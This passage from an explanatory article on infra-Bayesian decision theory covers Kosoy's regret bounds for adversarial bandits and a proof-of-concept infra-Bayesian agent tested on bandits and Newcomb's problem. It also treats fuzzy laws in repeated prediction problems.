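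Researchers measure how well a learner copes with this by its *regret*, which is the reward it could have earned had it known the environment from the start, minus the reward it earned. In her 2024 thesis, Kosoy proved bounds on regret for a setting in which the environment can respond to the agent's choice. In each round the agent chooses an option, called an arm. Each arm has a credal set of distributions over outcomes, and an opponent sees the agent's choice and then picks one distribution from that arm's set. The agent doesn't know which credal set belongs to which arm, but it knows a class of hypotheses that contains the truth.

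One of her examples is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights each day. Residents know the settings in advance and decide whether to drive to the beach or the cinema, for reasons the city can't predict. The city assumes only that the expected total of these trips is some constant, which it doesn't know. A small change in the lights might send everyone to the beach, so the city can't assume that similar settings have similar results. It can still learn which fixed setting is best when the residents respond in the worst way the assumption allows.

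For hypotheses with a suitable linear structure, Kosoy's algorithm has a regret of at most order √N after N rounds, up to logarithmic factors. Ignoring those factors, the bound on average regret per round falls to a tenth when the number of rounds grows a hundredfold. Regret here is measured against the best worst-case value, which is a weaker standard than the best reward the agent could have earned against the opponent's actual choices.

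How much this guarantees in Newcomb's problem depends on which hypotheses the agent considers. Suppose its only hypothesis is that the opaque box might be full or empty, whatever it does. The worst case is 0 for one-boxing and 0.1 for two-boxing, so an agent that two-boxes forever has no regret. This hypothesis is true but too vague to help. Now suppose the agent also considers the hypothesis that the box is full exactly when it one-boxes. If this is also true, the agent can have low regret relative to it only by earning close to 0.8 per round, so it must learn to one-box.

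Kosoy's algorithm builds on a method called *upper confidence bound*, in which the agent chooses the arm whose value could be highest given its data. With credal sets, the agent can be optimistic about which hypothesis is true and pessimistic about what the opponent will do under that hypothesis. Suppose it considers two hypotheses about Newcomb's problem: the opaque box is always empty, or it is full exactly when the agent takes one box. Two-boxing gives the same result under both, so an agent that always two-boxes could never tell them apart. An optimistic agent takes one box because it would get 0.8 if the second hypothesis were true. If the box is full, the agent has refuted the first hypothesis, and if it is empty, the agent has lost only 0.1 by taking one box.

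Optimism therefore gets the agent out of the self-confirming mistake in which it two-boxes forever because it expects an empty box. But like exploration, it doesn't help when a single trial could be catastrophic, because regret bounds for bandit problems assume that the agent can always try again.

### An infra-Bayesian agent in code

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. The agent stores its belief as a finite list of a-measures, each of which pairs a measure with a guaranteed utility. The full set of a-measures is infinite, but the program needs to track only its corners, because only corners can determine a worst case and updates never create new ones.

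The agent averages over the hypotheses it has probabilities for and takes the worst case over the others. In each round, it calculates the worst-case value of every policy on a grid, chooses the policy with the highest value, draws an action from that policy, and updates on the result.

In the first test, the agent had a single a-measure and chose between two arms that each gave a reward of 1 with a fixed, unknown probability. In four such environments, it behaved exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent, as the theory predicts.

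In the second test, the first arm's chance of giving a reward was between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second arm's was between 0.4 and 0.8. These chances could change every round, perhaps under an opponent's control. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. At worst, it averages 0.3 less per round than the better arm would give, whereas an agent committed to the first arm can average 0.5 less. However, Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme combination of chances. They acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior would also pull the second arm.

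In the Newcomb test, a full opaque box was worth 10 and the transparent box was worth 1. The predictor's accuracy α ranged from 0.5 (chance) to 1. An agent that always one-boxes earns 10α on average, and one that always two-boxes earns 10(1 − α) + 1, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose the better policy on each side of that threshold.

Aryal and colleagues take this as evidence that infra-Bayesian decision theory selects the best action for the correct reason. The test is too weak to show this, because they gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy, and a model of how predictions depend on policy. The agent therefore already had a correct first-person description and only had to find the best policy. An evidential decision theorist with the same information would also one-box. The agent also didn't derive its counterfactuals from a third-person description,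 which is the step that Appel's theorem is about.

In the last test, the agent did have to learn which of two arms paid 1 with probability 0.7 and which paid 1 with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1,000. The regret figures imply that this chance was 1% and that each run lasted 100 rounds. The infra-Bayesian agent had ordinary probabilities for which arm paid more, but none for whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agents in the table picked the arm with the highest expected reward.

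| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 9.6 | 0.040 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 609.6 | 0.650 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0.000 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 0.4 | 0.015 |

In the mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. In the mostly safe worlds, it did nearly as badly as possible. Pulling the worse arm of a safe world adds 0.4 to regret each round, so a regret of 39.6 means it pulled that arm 99 times out of 100. It worked out which arm gave more reward but avoided that arm in case it was a trap, so it gathered almost no evidence about whether it was one.

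This is the opposite of what Kosoy's algorithm relies on. An agent that is pessimistic about which hypothesis is true, and not only about what happens under it, may never collect the data that would correct its counterfactuals. That can be acceptable when the alternative is a loss of 1,000. But such an agent would learn poorly in Newcomb's problem, because a pessimist who thinks the opaque box may always be empty never learns what one-boxing would have earned.

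All the tests are also *stateless*, meaning each round consists of one choice and one result. Counterfactual mugging and transparent Newcomb don't fit this format, because in both problems the agent sees something before it acts, and the outcome depends on what it would have done had it seen something else. Aryal and colleagues list multi-step decisions as future work. They add that their agent's regret still grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so its average regret per round doesn't shrink towards zero.

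### Fuzzy laws

In multi-step problems, an agent needs hypotheses in which predictions can depend on policy and the agent can act on what it sees. *Fuzzy laws* have this form. They are the first-person descriptions behind Gelb's models with losses. In those models, missing probability represents a contradiction and so replaces the Nirvana state.

A fuzzy law takes a policy and returns a closed, convex set of *contributions*, which assign non-negative weights that add up to at most 1. The set must also contain every contribution obtained by lowering a member's weights. In terms of utility, a contribution is an a-measure whose guaranteed utility equals the amount by which its weights fall short of 1. The agent evaluates the policy by the highest expected loss in the set.

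"Fuzzy" means that a distribution can belong to a set partially, whereas it either belongs to an ordinary credal set or doesn't. Suppose the predictor in counterfactual mugging wrongly expects a paying agent to refuse. After heads, the agent contradicts the prediction by paying, so only a weight of 0.5 on "tails, not rewarded" remains. The distribution that gives this history probability 1 isn't in the set for the policy of paying, but the same distribution scaled by 0.5 is, so the original distribution belongs to the set to degree 0.5.

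Fuzzy laws give the right answer in a single round of the original Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging. The proof of Gelb's theorem about repeated problems shows why many rounds are enough for transparent Newcomb with a predictor that sometimes errs. Suppose an agent follows the best policy in every round, and an opponent can make harmful false predictions, each of which has some chance of being refuted. If *a* is the highest probability that such a prediction escapes refutation in one round, then after *m* of them a weight of at most *aᵐ* remains, and the total loss can't exceed that weight. The opponent therefore has to keep *m* small, so most rounds have correct predictions and only the ordinary loss.

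With a 1% error rate, *a* is 0.99, and a correctly predicted one-boxer has a loss of 0.207 per round. If each round counts for 99.99% as much as the one before, the argument shows that the agent gets a utility of at least 0.78, close to the 0.793 it gets from correct predictions. If each round counts for only 99% as much, this lower bound falls to 0.44, because the opponent can reduce the agent's utility in the early rounds, which count the most.

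The theorem is about how a fuzzy law ranks policies, and it doesn't explain how an agent would learn that law. To learn it, the agent still needs the law among its hypotheses and a learning method with low regret. The theorem also assumes that every round starts afresh. An agent can meet a predictor with two boxes many times, but a hitchhiker whom the driver wrongly leaves in the desert gets no second round.
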